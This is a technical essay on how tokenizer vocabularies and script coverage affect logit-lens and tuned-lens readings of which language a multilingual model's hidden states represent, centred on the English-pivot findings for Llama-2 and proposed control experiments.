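Odia and Burmese words are hard to decode partly because the tokenizer has few tokens for them. BPE gives a word its own token only if the word's pieces occur together often enough in the tokenizer's training text. The mix of languages in that text therefore determines which languages get whole-word tokens.

Suppose the text contains 900 million English words and 1 million Estonian ones, and the last merge that fits into the vocabulary joins a pair that occurs 5,000 times. An English word that appears once in every 10,000 English words occurs 90,000 times, so it gets a token. An Estonian word that is just as common within Estonian occurs 100 times and stays split into pieces. To reach 5,000, it would have to appear once in every 200 Estonian words, and only a few words, such as the one for "and", are that common. Estonian nouns also have many case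 forms, which divide a word's count among several spellings.

Whether a vocabulary can show a language also depends on the language's script. Estonian uses the Latin alphabet, so the tokenizer can build its words from pieces that English text put into the vocabulary. Burmese has no letters in common with English. Each Burmese letter takes three bytes, and a byte-level tokenizer needs two merges to join them into one token. If Burmese text is too rare for the tokenizer to learn those merges, the vocabulary contains no Burmese letters, so Burmese can appear in a projected list only as byte tokens.

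A list can look English for reasons unrelated to the hidden state. If a state represented an Estonian word that has no token of its own, the list could show at best one of the word's pieces, and English words may use the same piece.

### Whole words in Llama-2

Wendler and colleagues counted how many of their test words are single tokens in Llama-2's vocabulary of 32,000.

| Language | Test words | Single tokens | Share |
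|---|---|---|---|
| French | 56 | 31 | 55% |
| German | 104 | 45 | 43% |
| Russian | 115 | 15 | 13% |
| Estonian | 99 | 1 | 1% |
| Chinese | 139 | 139 | 100%, by selection |
| English | 132 | 132 | 100%, by selection |

The researchers searched the vocabulary for single-token Chinese words whose English translations are also single tokens, then translated these words into the other languages. Because they chose the words this way, the 100% for Chinese and English doesn't estimate how much of either language the vocabulary covers.

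The remaining figures are rough estimates for a small set of words, mostly nouns. The filter that removed translations sharing a first token with the English word may also have lowered the French and German figures, because words that resemble English ones could well have their own token more often than others.

### Newer and larger vocabularies

A related measure, available for newer vocabularies, is how often the tokenizer falls back on bytes. In *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) ran three tokenizers on 540 MB of public text in 33 languages. The table gives the percentage of tokens that stand for a single byte of a character outside the basic English set.

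| Language | Qwen3.8 (248,077 tokens) | MiniMax-M3.1-Flash (200,061) | MiniCPM5-2B (130,560) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.033 |
| German | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.15 |
| Thai | 0.063 | 13.4 | 0.29 |
| Hindi | 0.12 | 4.76 | 8.41 |
| Arabic | 0.21 | 0.14 | 22.5 |
| Georgian | 0.64 | 45.1 | 51.8 |
| Burmese | 6.42 | 53.9 | 53.9 |
| Amharic | 45.1 | 88.3 | 88.7 |

Qwen3.8 hardly ever uses bytes for Russian, Thai or Hindi, but nearly half of its Amharic tokens are bytes. A larger vocabulary usually reduces the use of bytes, and *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (2026) likewise notes that very large vocabularies partly make up for poor coverage of a script. Thai is an exception, since MiniMax uses far more bytes for it than MiniCPM5 does, despite having a 50% larger vocabulary. This is probably because MiniCPM5's tokenizer was trained on text with a larger share of Thai.

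Most words can be split into pieces even when the percentage of bytes is low. On Hindi text, Qwen3.8's tokens average 6.1 bytes. At three bytes per character, that is about two letters or vowel signs, compared with about four letters in English, so many Hindi words must still be in pieces. Mehta and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-4B splits several languages less than an older Qwen3 model did, but languages in non-Latin scripts still needed more tokens than English.

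Coverage can also depend on a vocabulary that another company built. According to *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), Llama 3's vocabulary extends the one OpenAI built for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *The Vocabulary Tax* (Singkul, 2026) measures the share of tokens in scripts other than Thai and Latin, which someone who writes only Thai and English would never use. These tokens make up 2.2% of the OpenAI vocabulary's 100,256 tokens (about 2,200) and 15.7% of Llama 3's 128,256 (about 20,100). If Meta kept the whole older vocabulary, about 18,000 of the 28,000 tokens it added are in those scripts.

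Some languages gained almost nothing from such additions. Singkul found hardly any tokens for Lao or Punjabi in the vocabularies examined, so words in either language could almost never appear in a list from those models.

### Tokens that belong to several languages

Even a whole word may not identify a language. Wendler and colleagues give the example of "an", which is an article in English, a preposition in German and the word for "year" in French. They avoided the problem by using prompts with one obvious answer and counting only that answer and its English translation. This works for a fixed set of test words but leaves the other tokens in a list unlabeled.

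Chinese and Japanese share many characters. Jinnai (2026), in *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, trained a model to reason in Japanese and used the logit lens to see which language its layers favoured at the start of the reasoning. Because many tokens could be either Japanese or Chinese, the paper distinguishes only English from non-English tokens.

Jinnai could classify the written reasoning more easily than single tokens, by checking whether it contained any hiragana, which Japanese uses and Chinese does not. A single token often contains none, so counting only hiragana tokens would miss much of the Japanese. On inspection, the trained model's tokens looked mostly Japanese from the early layers, while two comparison models had many Chinese ones, a difference that can't be seen in a total for all non-English tokens.

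Sorting tokens by script is easier than sorting them by language, but it still can't always separate languages that share characters. In *NusaAksara*, Adilazuarda, Wijanarko and colleagues (2025) sorted Llama 3.1's vocabulary by script and counted 4,070 Japanese tokens but only 1,307 Chinese ones. The Japanese group probably includes many characters that both languages use. The Latin group is broader still, covering English, German, Vietnamese and most programming code.

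Byte tokens are the hardest to assign to a language. The character 花 (flower) consists of the bytes E8, 8A and B1. E8 narrows down the script, because the thousands of characters it begins are all Chinese, but Japanese uses many of them too. Adding 8A leaves 64 candidates, including 芽 (bud) and 芳 (fragrant). B1 alone doesn't indicate the language, because it is also the last byte of the Spanish ñ (C3 B1), the Greek α (CE B1) and the Russian б (D0 B1). Bytes that never begin a character, such as 8A and B1, made up 88% of the fallback bytes for Qwen3.8 in the byte counts by Zhang and colleagues, under the main assumed mix of training text.

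GPT-2-style tokenizers store each byte as a printable character, so software can display bytes in the wrong script. *Tokenization and Representation Biases in Multilingual Models on Dialectal NLP Tasks* (2025) gives the example of the Arabic letter س, which appears as "Ø³" in Llama 3.2. Anyone counting scripts without converting such strings back would record a Latin letter.

### Romanised pieces before the output

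Latin letters can also appear in a list because the model represents how a word sounds. *The Latin Substrate* (Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues, 2026) studies transliteration, or writing a word in another script. In one example, Llama-2-13B converts the Malayalam word for tiger, "kaduva", into Devanagari. In the middle and upper layers, the logit lens shows the fragments "ka", "adu" and "va" before the Devanagari characters appear. Each fragment matches the sound of what the model is about to write.

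To measure this, the researchers gave five models about 130 Malayalam words to write in Arabic, Telugu, Devanagari, Cyrillic and Greek script. The models were Llama-2-13B, the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1, and the 8B and 32B versions of Aya Expanse. A second experiment started from Greek words. For each of the last ten layers, they calculated

latent fraction = (steps at which a romanised piece has a probability above 0.1) / (all steps),

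averaged over the words. Romanised pieces appeared with all five target scripts, and the pattern was similar across the models. The paper plots the rates without listing them, but reports that they were consistently higher than those an earlier study had found for translation, repetition and fill-in-the-blank tasks.

Gaps in the vocabulary could explain part of this. If the target script has no token for a syllable, the lens can show it only in Latin letters or as bytes. Adilazuarda and colleagues list no Telugu tokens for Llama 3.1. But they count 6,515 Cyrillic tokens, and romanised pieces also appear when the target is Cyrillic, so missing tokens can't be the whole explanation. The large number of Latin tokens also doesn't explain why the *correct* syllable has a probability above 0.1. Comparing the latent fraction with the number of tokens in each target script would help show how much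 the vocabulary contributes.

The researchers then tested what controls the script of the output. They took 900 sentences in Hindi and Arabic, each written in its own script and in Latin letters, and calculated the average difference between the two sets of hidden states at every layer. Adding or subtracting this difference while the model answered new prompts switched the script of its answers and largely preserved their meaning. Switching from Latin letters to the native script was more reliable than the reverse.

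An average of the Hindi and Arabic directions also turned the scripts of other languages into Latin in most cases. The reversed average had no single target script, and occasionally moved Polish towards Cyrillic, Indonesian towards Thai and French towards Arabic.

In another experiment, they copied the outputs of individual attention heads from a run in one script into a run in the other. To rank the heads, they measured the change in

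ln(sum of e^score over native-script tokens) − ln(sum of e^score over Latin tokens).

Llama 3.1's vocabulary has 97,272 Latin tokens and 905 Devanagari ones. If all scores were equal, the Latin group would lead by ln(97,272/905), or 4.7. Measuring only the change removes this lead but still leaves out tokens that hold just part of a Devanagari character. The next table avoids this problem because it gives the percentage of generated answers that switched script, for Hindi in Llama-3.1-8B.

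| Intervention | Latin to Devanagari | Devanagari to Latin |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the top five heads, first token only | 36 | 4 |
| Copy the top five heads, every token | 100 | 77 |
| Set the top ten heads to zero | 0 | 20 |

Copying five random heads never switched the script. The top heads for Hindi and Arabic also worked in most other languages tested, including Russian and Greek. This is good evidence that a few late heads help select the output script. The zeroing result somewhat supports the paper's view that Latin is the default, although 80% of answers stayed in Devanagari.

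None of these interventions shows that the romanised pieces are a necessary step. Showing this would require removing them from the middle layers and checking whether the transliteration fails. Gurgurov and colleagues treat the lens result as a sign of what can be decoded rather than direct causal evidence.

### A baseline for each script

A list contains unusually many English tokens if it has more than the same vocabulary would produce by chance. The simplest baseline is each script's share of the vocabulary. The next table uses Adilazuarda and colleagues' counts for Llama 3.1.

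| Script | Tokens | Share | Expected in a top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin | 97,272 | 76.2% | 7.6 |
| Cyrillic | 6,515 | 5.1% | 0.5 |
| Chinese and Japanese | 5,377 | 4.2% | 0.4 |
| Arabic | 3,714 | 2.9% | 0.3 |
| Korean | 2,289 | 1.8% | 0.2 |
| Devanagari | 905 | 0.7% | 0.07 |
| Bengali | 2 | 0.002% | 0.0002 |

These counts seem reliable, since the scripts other than Latin and Thai add up to 15.8%, almost the same as Singkul's 15.7%. At this baseline, chance alone would put about eight Latin tokens in a top ten. If each token were drawn independently, about 7% of top-ten lists would be entirely Latin. Five Cyrillic tokens, by contrast, would be almost ten times the expected number. The Latin share is only an upper limit for English, because it includes every other language written in that script.

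However, a projection draws some tokens more often than others. If the vector consists of random normal numbers, the score of token t has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of |u_t|, the length of its row. If a token needs a score of 4 to be among the top few, one with a row of length 1 reaches it about 3 times in 100,000, and one with a row of length 1.1 about 14 times. A script whose tokens have slightly longer rows can therefore be much more common in the lists than in the vocabulary. This may favour English, because Zhang and colleagues found that row length rises with a token's frequency, up to a point that differs between models.

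The second part of the baseline is therefore each script's share of the top tokens for random vectors. The random vectors should have the same mean and spread as the real ones, as in the annotation study of 2022. A stable average requires many random vectors, since rows of one script may lie close together and fill a single list. Papers should report both the real and random shares, because their ratio can mislead. If the random share of Latin is 76%, even an all-Latin list has a ratio of only 1.3.

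Each lens also needs its own baseline. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that in early layers, the tuned lens gives frequent tokens about as much probability as the final layer does, while the logit lens gives them far less. If most frequent tokens are English, the tuned lens will show more English than the logit lens in those layers, whatever the hidden state represents.

For the logit lens, the early layers provide a rough check. Wendler and colleagues measured an entropy of about 14 bits in Llama-2's early layers, close to the 15 bits of an even distribution over 32,000 tokens, so each script's probability there should be fairly close to its share of the vocabulary.

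Adilazuarda et al. and Singkul published vocabulary shares for other purposes. The lens studies by Wendler et al., Gurgurov et al. and Jinnai do not compare their results with script shares for random vectors. This omission matters most for Jinnai, whose measure groups all tokens into English and non-English, and less for Wendler et al., who track the probability of one particular word, such as "flower". Chance would rarely pick out that word from Llama-2's 32,000 tokens, however many of them are English.

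## The English-pivot experiment and the tokenizer explanation

If chance can't explain why the lens shows "flower" in Llama-2's middle layers, either the model or the method must favour the English word. Wendler and colleagues designed their experiment to test an already popular idea. They quote a 2023 news report that a chatbot thinks in English and translates into Estonian only at the last moment. Their paper turned this into a research claim and won an Outstanding Paper Award at the 2024 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They also raise the possibility that the tokenizer is partly responsible.

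### Three tasks for Llama-2

Meta trained Llama-2 on two trillion tokens of text, 89.7% of it English. German made up 0.17% and Chinese 0.13%, which still amounts to 3.4 billion and 2.6 billion tokens. The experiment covered all three sizes of the model: 7B with 32 layers, 13B with 40 and 70B with 80.

They wrote prompts that have only one obvious next word. In the translation task, a prompt lists four words with their translations and then a fifth without one. In the French-to-Chinese example, the first four are the words for virtue, seat, snow and mountain, and the prompt ends with

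Français: "fleur" - 中文: "

where 中文 means "Chinese". The correct continuation is 花, the word for flower. The repetition task uses the same layout with the same word on both sides, so the model only has to copy 花. In the cloze task, the model fills a gap in a sentence, for example one about something that people give as a gift and find in gardens. GPT-4 wrote these sentences in English, and the researchers translated them with DeepL.

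They applied the logit lens at every layer to the hidden state at the final quotation mark. They recorded the probabilities of the correct word in the target language and its English translation, counting every token that can begin each word.

All three model sizes showed the same pattern in translation into Chinese and in the Chinese cloze task. In the first half of the layers, neither the English word nor the Chinese word had a noticeable probability. Around the middle, the probability of the English word rose sharply and then declined, while that of the Chinese word rose slowly. The Chinese word then overtook the English one, and its probability jumped in the last five layers. In translations from German, French and Russian, the probability of the input word stayed at zero throughout, so the lens was not simply showing the input word.

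The same order (noise, English, target language) appeared for all the main languages, tasks and model sizes, except in the Chinese repetition task. It also appeared for Chinese in Mistral-7B, a model from another company.

The paper also has a map of hidden states and tokens, in which the paths from German to Chinese first pass through a cluster of English tokens. The map is a good illustration but adds little evidence, because its distances come from the same lens probabilities.

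### Three phases and token energy

For translation into Chinese with the 70B model, Wendler and colleagues divide the layers into three phases.

| Layers | Entropy of the lens's probabilities | Token energy | More probable word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | about 20% | neither |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English |
| 71–80 | low | rises to 30% | Chinese |

Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread across tokens. An entropy of 14 bits is close to an even spread, and 1 to 2 bits is equivalent to choosing among two to four equally likely tokens.

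Token energy measures how far a hidden state points in the directions that the rows of W_U use. To calculate it, one takes the cosine between the hidden state h and each row, squares the cosines and averages them. The result is then divided by the same average for pairs of rows:

E(h)² = [(1/v) Σ_t cos²(h, u_t)] / [(1/v²) Σ_t Σ_s cos²(u_t, u_s)].

Here v is the number of tokens (32,000), and t and s each run over the whole vocabulary. The table gives E, the square root. A value of 100% means the hidden state is as close to the rows as a typical row is to the others.

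Suppose, as a simplification, that the rows lie in a plane and point evenly in every direction within it. E is then the cosine of the angle between the hidden state and the plane. At 20% the angle is about 78 degrees, and at 30% about 73 degrees, so in both cases most of the hidden state is perpendicular to the plane. This perpendicular part doesn't affect any token's score, so the lens can't show it, but later layers can still use it.

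The real rows extend into all 8,192 dimensions, but unevenly, with a quarter of their principal components accounting for half of the variation. Every direction therefore affects the lens's output at least slightly, so being "outside the token space" is a matter of degree.

In the second phase, the entropy falls sharply while the token energy stays the same. A rough calculation shows how this can happen. After normalisation, a hidden state in the 70B model has a length of about 90, and the average row has a length of 1.52. A cosine of 0.1 with one row gives a score of 90 × 1.52 × 0.1, or about 13.7. If every other token scored zero, this one would have a probability of about 97%. Yet a single cosine of 0.1 adds almost nothing to an average over 32,000 rows. A turn towards one word or a few related words therefore shows up in the entropy but not in the token energy.

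### Concepts biased towards English

Wendler and colleagues interpret the phases as three spaces. In the first, input space, the model combines word pieces and builds a representation of the text it has read. In the second, concept space, the hidden state represents an idea such as "flower" along with information about the context and the required language. In the third, output space, the model turns the idea into a particular word and drops information that isn't needed to predict the next token.

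The paper illustrates this with a globe. The tokens lie around the equator, with English on one side and Chinese on the other, and the position from front to back represents a concept, which in the sketch is the degree of sweetness. The hidden state starts at the north pole, far from every token, moves towards the right degree of sweetness, and then moves along the equator to the Chinese side. English words appear midway because their rows point more strongly in the direction of the concept, which the paper attributes to the large amount of English in the training text.

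Wendler and colleagues conclude that the model's internal common language consists of concepts biased towards English. If the model wrote "flower" internally and then translated it, one might expect token energy in layers 41 to 70 to be as high as in the last ten layers, where the hidden state is ready to produce a word. But it is still low in those earlier layers. They say that English could still be called a pivot in its meanings, though not in its words.

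The energy figures are consistent with this conclusion but don't prove it. They show that the hidden state contains a great deal besides the next word, but the English word could be part of that. The paper also compares hidden states only with tokens. A random vector would also have a token energy above zero, since its average squared cosine with any row is 1/8,192. If the rows were spread evenly over all dimensions, every vector would have an energy of 100%. They aren't, so the figure for a random vector must be lower, but the paper doesn't report it. Without that figure, one can't tell whether 20% is above or below chance.

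Separating the English tokens by spelling could help show whether the model is preparing to write an English word or representing a concept that merely lies close to English rows. The English total includes tokens with a leading space, such as " flower", which would be the wrong spelling after the prompt's opening quotation mark. If most of the English probability is on these tokens, the model is unlikely to be preparing to write them, and the concept explanation becomes more plausible. The paper doesn't report separate probabilities for tokens with and without the space.

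### How a tokenizer could produce the detour

A tokenizer could make English come first in two ways. It could affect only the reading, because if the vocabulary has a token for "flower" but none for the target word, the lens can show only the English word clearly. It could also affect what the model learned, because a model that always received a German word in pieces might have learned to connect its meaning more closely with a whole English word. Wendler and colleagues seem to mean the second when they write that tokenization forces hidden states through a space biased towards English.

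The researchers suggest that the detour through English is weaker where a language has its own whole-word tokens, based on results from the repetition task. When the model copies Chinese words, all of which are single tokens, the Chinese word rises together with the English one or even faster. When it copies German, French or Russian words, of which only 43%, 55% and 13% respectively are single tokens, the English word rises first.

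This comparison has only four languages, and Chinese differs from the other three in its script and in having test words that are one character long, as well as in its tokens. If the number of single tokens were the main cause, the detour should also be longest in Russian and shortest in French, but the paper doesn't report whether it is. A better check would stay within one language and use the data already collected to compare the 45 German words that have their own token with the 59 that don't. Single-token words are usually more frequent, so the two groups would need to be matched for frequency as far as possible.

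Other work supports the idea that a word is at a disadvantage when it lacks its own token. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) compared strings that narrowly made it into a vocabulary with strings that narrowly missed it. Strings near the cut-off are otherwise similar, so a jump in probability there is probably due to the token itself. In models with 850 million parameters, having its own token made a string about 2.7 times as probable. In some models with under 100 million parameters, the factor reached about 17.

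If a factor of 2.7 also applied at a middle layer, an even split between two translations would become 73% for the word with its own token and 27% for the other. But Lesci and colleagues measured the final output and multiplied the probabilities of all the pieces of a split word. The sum used for Llama-2 includes the first piece's full probability, which offsets at least part of the split word's disadvantage.

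Experiments with romanised text provide a more direct hint. In *RomanLens*, Saji, Husain and colleagues (2025) had Llama-2 and other models translate words into languages such as Malayalam, in both the native script and Latin letters. The target word typically became visible one or two layers earlier in Latin letters. Since the language and meaning are the same in both cases, the difference must come from how the word is written. The tokens could explain it, but so could how often the model saw each spelling in training.

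Wendler and colleagues counted the target word only in its own script, so their measurements left out the romanised pieces that the lens shows before the native script. Their curves could therefore understate the probability of the target language for Russian, and perhaps for Chinese.

### Evidence against a tokenizer cause

The Chinese results in the other two tasks, translation and cloze, are the strongest objection to the tokenizer explanation. In both, the correct answer and its English equivalent are single tokens, so the lens could show 花 as easily as "flower". English still comes first in all three model sizes, which a lack of tokens for the answer can't explain.

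English words have more tokens that count towards their total, including spelling variants and short prefixes. This could make the English lead look larger than it is, but it can't have created the lead in the "fleur" example, because "flower" is the top single token at the middle layers there.

Fragments in the prompt could still contribute to the English bias, because the researchers controlled the tokens of the answer but not those of the prompt. In the translation task, the input is a German, French or Russian word, often split into several tokens. In the Chinese cloze task, the sentence around the gap can contain any character, and Llama-2 has no token for many of them. *Continual Pre-Training for Cross-Lingual LLM Adaptation* (Fujii, Nakamura and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of 猫 (cat), which Llama-2 reads as three byte tokens. The repetition task is the only one in which the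 words in the prompt are also single tokens, and it is the one in which English doesn't come first.

This pattern would fit an effect of fragmented input, but it would fit equally well if copying is simply easier than translating. The existing data could also help here, because some of the German-to-Chinese prompts contain a German word that is a single token. If English comes first in these prompts as often as in the rest, fragments in the word to be translated are not the cause.

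Estonian is also a problem for the tokenizer explanation. In a supplementary test with the 7B model, Wendler and colleagues found that copying Estonian words looks most like copying Chinese ones. The Estonian word overtakes the English one as early as the intermediate layers, although only one of the 99 Estonian words is a single token. If whole-word tokens were necessary to avoid a detour through English, the detour should have been longer for Estonian than for German or French.

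The researchers don't explain this result. The model may have learned very little about the Estonian words. In the cloze task, Llama-2-7B never produced the right Estonian word with any noticeable probability. But it can copy a word without having learned it. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) point out in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* that copying can rely on a spelling already in the text. When the model copies a German word it has learned, it might also activate the related English word, while it might copy an unfamiliar Estonian word only as a string. Invented words of one, two and three tokens would test this explanation. If the model copies them without any sign of English, familiarity matters more than the number of tokens.

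The counting method may also have favored Estonian, since most of its words start with a short piece that other words share. This makes the Estonian result weaker evidence than the Chinese one. The Estonian result also covers only one model size. In the translation task, Estonian follows the usual order, with English first and Estonian in the final layers.

### What the choice of words leaves out

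Because of how the researchers chose the words, the English word is always a single token. The next table shows which combinations the repetition and cloze tasks cover.

| | English word is one token | English word is several tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Other word is one token | 139 Chinese, 45 German, 31 French, 15 Russian | no words |
| Other word is several tokens | 59 German, 25 French, 100 Russian | no words |

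The empty column is a serious gap for the tokenizer question. If English leads because its words are whole tokens, the lead should shrink or disappear when the English word is split and the Chinese word is a single token. Such pairs are possible, since a Chinese character can have an English translation too rare to have its own token. They might be hard to find in Llama-2, whose vocabulary covers English much better than Chinese.

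The selection also limits the claim mostly to common nouns with a close English equivalent. A model may process "flower" through an idea close to the English word but treat a term for a local dish or a legal institution quite differently. The experiment can't show this because the list has no words without a simple English equivalent.

Removing translations that share a first token with the English word limits the claim further, because it takes out the words that most resemble English. Only 56 French words were left.

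A weakness of the cloze sentences is that they were machine-translated from English, and such translations often keep some of the structure of the source. If that makes the hidden states more English, the English word should have a smaller lead in sentences by native writers.

### The comparison that would decide it

The experiment shows that English comes first for common words in Llama-2, as read by the logit lens. It can't separate the effect of the tokenizer from that of the training text, because English is favoured in both. Comparing Llama-2 with models from other countries doesn't separate them either. Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, applied similar tasks to Llama-2 and two models for Japanese, but the vocabularies and the training texts change together:

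| Model | Tokens in vocabulary | Japanese share of training text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 32,000 | 0.1% |
| Swallow | 43,176 | 90% of further training |
| LLM-jp | 96,867 | 50% |

The tokenizer stays the same throughout a training run, so comparing checkpoints from one run can show the effect of training alone. *OpenSeal* (2026) makes this comparison for two 7B models on the Chinese cloze task. English clearly led at layer 24 across the checkpoints, while the change to Chinese around layer 30 developed differently in the two models. More training therefore does not simply remove the English phase, but these results don't show what effect a different tokenizer would have had.

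The decisive test would vary the tokenizer and keep the rest fixed. The closest match to the original experiment would use Swallow. Fujii and colleagues made it by adding 11,176 Japanese tokens to Llama-2's vocabulary and training the model further, mostly on Japanese. They also trained a version without the added tokens, and found that the larger vocabulary made little difference to most tasks, apart from summarisation. They compared the versions' task results, not their middle layers. Applying the lens to both would show whether whole Japanese tokens shorten the English phase in a model derived from Llama-2.

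Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *TokSuite*, trained from scratch and released 14 models with about a billion parameters each that differ only in their tokenizer. Tokens that occur in several vocabularies start training with the same vectors. Each model saw about 100 billion tokens, 40 billion of them English and 15 billion each Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi. But the same number of tokens covers different amounts of text, about 278 GB with one tokenizer and 471 GB with another. A model whose tokenizer covers Chinese well therefore also learns from more text.

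Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026), in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, control which languages shape the vocabulary. Four of their 54 tokenizers were built from English only, 6 languages, 21 languages and 31 languages, respectively. The models that use these four were all trained on the same mixture of 31 languages. Leaving a language out of the tokenizer's text made the model worse at predicting that language in every case, so a tokenizer affects more than what a lens can display.

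The models are public, and the repetition task would be a good place to start because it is the easiest for a small model. If the tokenizer causes the detour, English should lead for more layers in the models whose tokenizer left out the tested language. If the share of English in the training text causes it, English should lead for about the same number of layers in all four models.

A negative result would need careful interpretation. These models have 1.27 billion parameters and saw only 9.2 billion tokens, so they may be unable to translate. Their training mixture is also roughly 37% English, plus mathematics and code, compared with 89.7% English for Llama-2, so an English phase might be missing because English is less dominant. Testing that explanation would require repeating the experiment with a mixture closer to Llama-2's.

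Changing the vocabulary also changes what the lens can show, so a longer English phase could mean either that the model had learned a different route or only that the lens no longer had a token for the non-English word. To tell these apart, researchers would also need to compare the hidden states for translated words directly, without multiplying them by W_U.

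## How the choice of lens changes the apparent language

Bayazit and colleagues used several methods to estimate the language of the same hidden states from multilingual models, and one of these methods doesn't use W_U. The study covers up to 12 models and 27 languages. Most of the models have 7 to 9 billion parameters, and they range from GPT-2 to Apertus-8B, an open model built for many languages.

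Nobody can check such estimates against a correct answer, because hidden states have no language labels. The study can only test whether the methods agree, and they often don't.

### From a hidden state to a language

For prompts with a known answer, they used the copy, cloze and translation tasks familiar from the Llama-2 experiment. They added up the probabilities in Start(w) for the answer in each candidate language, then divided each sum by the total for all candidates:

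q(ℓ) = s(ℓ) / Σ s(ℓ′),

where s(ℓ) is the sum for the answer in language ℓ. The values of q always add up to one, even if the lens gives almost no probability to any of the answers. If English gets 0.0006 and the other languages together get 0.0004, English has a share of 60%. They also kept words whose translations share a first token with the English word, which the Llama-2 experiment had removed.

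Open-ended prompts have no single correct continuation, so the researchers generated short continuations from an intermediate layer and classified them with GlotLID, a language identification program. One version always takes the most probable token. The other samples five continuations, drawing each token from the most probable ones that together hold 90% of the probability, and averages the results. The researchers restricted GlotLID to the candidate languages, so a string of unrelated fragments can still count towards one of them. They ran both versions with the plain logit lens and with a tuned lens.

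The last method is a Gaussian mixture. For each layer, the researchers collected hidden states from up to 100 texts per language and fitted a normal distribution to each language's states. For a new hidden state h, the probability of language ℓ is

q(ℓ) = N_ℓ(h) / Σ N_ℓ′(h),

where N_ℓ(h) is the density of language ℓ's distribution at h. The result is high for Turkish if h lies where the states for Turkish text usually lie. "English" therefore has a different meaning here. In the mixture, it means that the state resembles those the model has when it reads English, whereas in a lens it means that the state would lead to English output.

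### Dominance, pivot rate and agreement

Dominance is the probability of the top-ranked language. The pivot rate is the share of prompts where that language differs from the task's language. Agreement is the share of prompts where two methods rank the same language first. The next table gives invented estimates for one Turkish prompt.

| Method | English | Turkish | Finnish | Dominance | Pivot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
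| Logit lens | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | to English |
| Tuned lens | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.85 | none |
| Mixture | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.60 | to Finnish |

The logit lens and the mixture both show a pivot here, but to different languages, so a high pivot rate alone is not evidence of a pivot to English. The paper therefore plots pivots to English separately from pivots to other languages.

Both rates also depend on the number of candidate languages. A method that guessed at random among 21 languages would have a pivot rate of 95%, and two such methods would agree 5% of the time. With nine languages, the figures would be 89% and 11%. In the actual results, the longer list of languages likewise gave lower dominance and more pivots. When they compared stages of training, Bayazit and colleagues counted only pivots with a dominance of at least 0.6, a threshold that would exclude the logit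 lens's pivot in the table.

### More English from the logit lens

The most direct comparison uses 882 questions in ten languages from INCLUDE, a test of regional knowledge. None of the questions are in English, but English was included as a candidate language. The plain logit lens assigned much more probability to English than the tuned lens or the mixture did, and both of those favoured the language of the question. The gap between the logit lens and the mixture was clearest in the third quarter of the layers. The paper shows these results as bars without printing their values, so the exact sizes of the differences are not available.

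The next table summarises the paper's results for five models, ordered by their accuracy on INCLUDE. The lens results for Llama-2 and Aya-23 come from translation, and the lens result for OLMo-2 comes from a separate set of sentences.

| Model | INCLUDE accuracy | Readings through W_U | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 27.7% | English often high | pivots to English and to other languages |
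| OLMo-2-7B | 33.8% | moderate rate of confident pivots | high dominance in nearly all layers, few confident pivots |
| Aya-23-8B | 40.1% | English weaker than in Llama-2 | temporary rise in pivots to English |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.9% | English strong | favours the question's language |
| Apertus-8B | 53.1% | little English | pivots almost only to languages other than English |

For Apertus, both methods give English little probability, but they differ on other languages. The mixture sometimes ranks a third language above the language of the question.

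The disagreement also persists throughout training. Bayazit and colleagues examined ten checkpoints each of OLMo-2 and Apertus, from about 210 billion to 4 trillion training tokens, and agreement between the mixture and the lens stayed low in both models. It was lower in Apertus, even though dominance in its late layers rose to about 0.9 for both methods between 20% and 40% of the way through training. So even when one method shows high dominance, another may point to a different language. The choice of method made much more difference than the subject of the questions or later training to follow instructions.

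They also found that free continuations from the logit lens were more English than the sums over Start(w). This comparison is weaker because the sums come from translation prompts and the continuations from INCLUDE questions. The vocabulary could also explain part of the difference. With a vocabulary like Llama 3.1's, near-random output from a middle layer would be mostly in Latin script, and the classifier may mistake some of it for English. Running a baseline of random vectors through the same classifier would measure this effect.

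### Biases of the tuned lens and the mixture

The lower English share from the tuned lens and the mixture doesn't show that the logit lens is wrong. The tuned lens tends to show the model's final prediction early, and on a Turkish question that prediction is usually Turkish. This could make middle layers look Turkish even if the model were using something closer to English there, a possibility Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge.

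In early layers, the tuned lens may hardly use the hidden state. Gurnee and colleagues found that in roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, the tuned lens differed from the logit lens almost entirely because of the vector b_ℓ, which is the same for every text. The languages this vector favours depend on the fitting corpus. Bayazit and colleagues fitted their tuned lens on web text balanced across 27 languages, so only about 4% of it was English. The corpus could therefore have lowered the English share of the lens's output independently of the training target. Fitting the same tuned lens on mostly English text would help separate the two effects.

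The mixture has a different weakness. It learns whatever distinguishes the states for Hindi text from those for English text, including the script and how finely the tokenizer splits words. It could therefore classify a state that retains traces of the Devanagari input tokens as Hindi, even if that state represented an English word.

The researchers mention this problem but test only whether the results change with the subject matter or the list of languages. Their longer lists add languages that overlap with others in script or family, such as Marathi, which, like Hindi, is written in Devanagari. For a given model and method, the curves across layers kept much the same shape, so the results look stable, but these tests don't separate language from script. Hindi written in Latin letters would be a better test, and Gurgurov and colleagues have already used paired sentences of this kind. If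 the mixture identifies Hindi in Devanagari but assigns the romanised version to a language normally written in Latin letters, it relies on the script.

The mixture can also be overconfident, because it treats the dimensions as independent and multiplies their evidence together. If each of 500 dimensions favours Turkish over English by only 2%, the combined odds are 1.02⁵⁰⁰, or about 20,000 to 1. But many dimensions may carry the same information. A dominance of 0.9 from the mixture is therefore not comparable with 0.9 from a lens.

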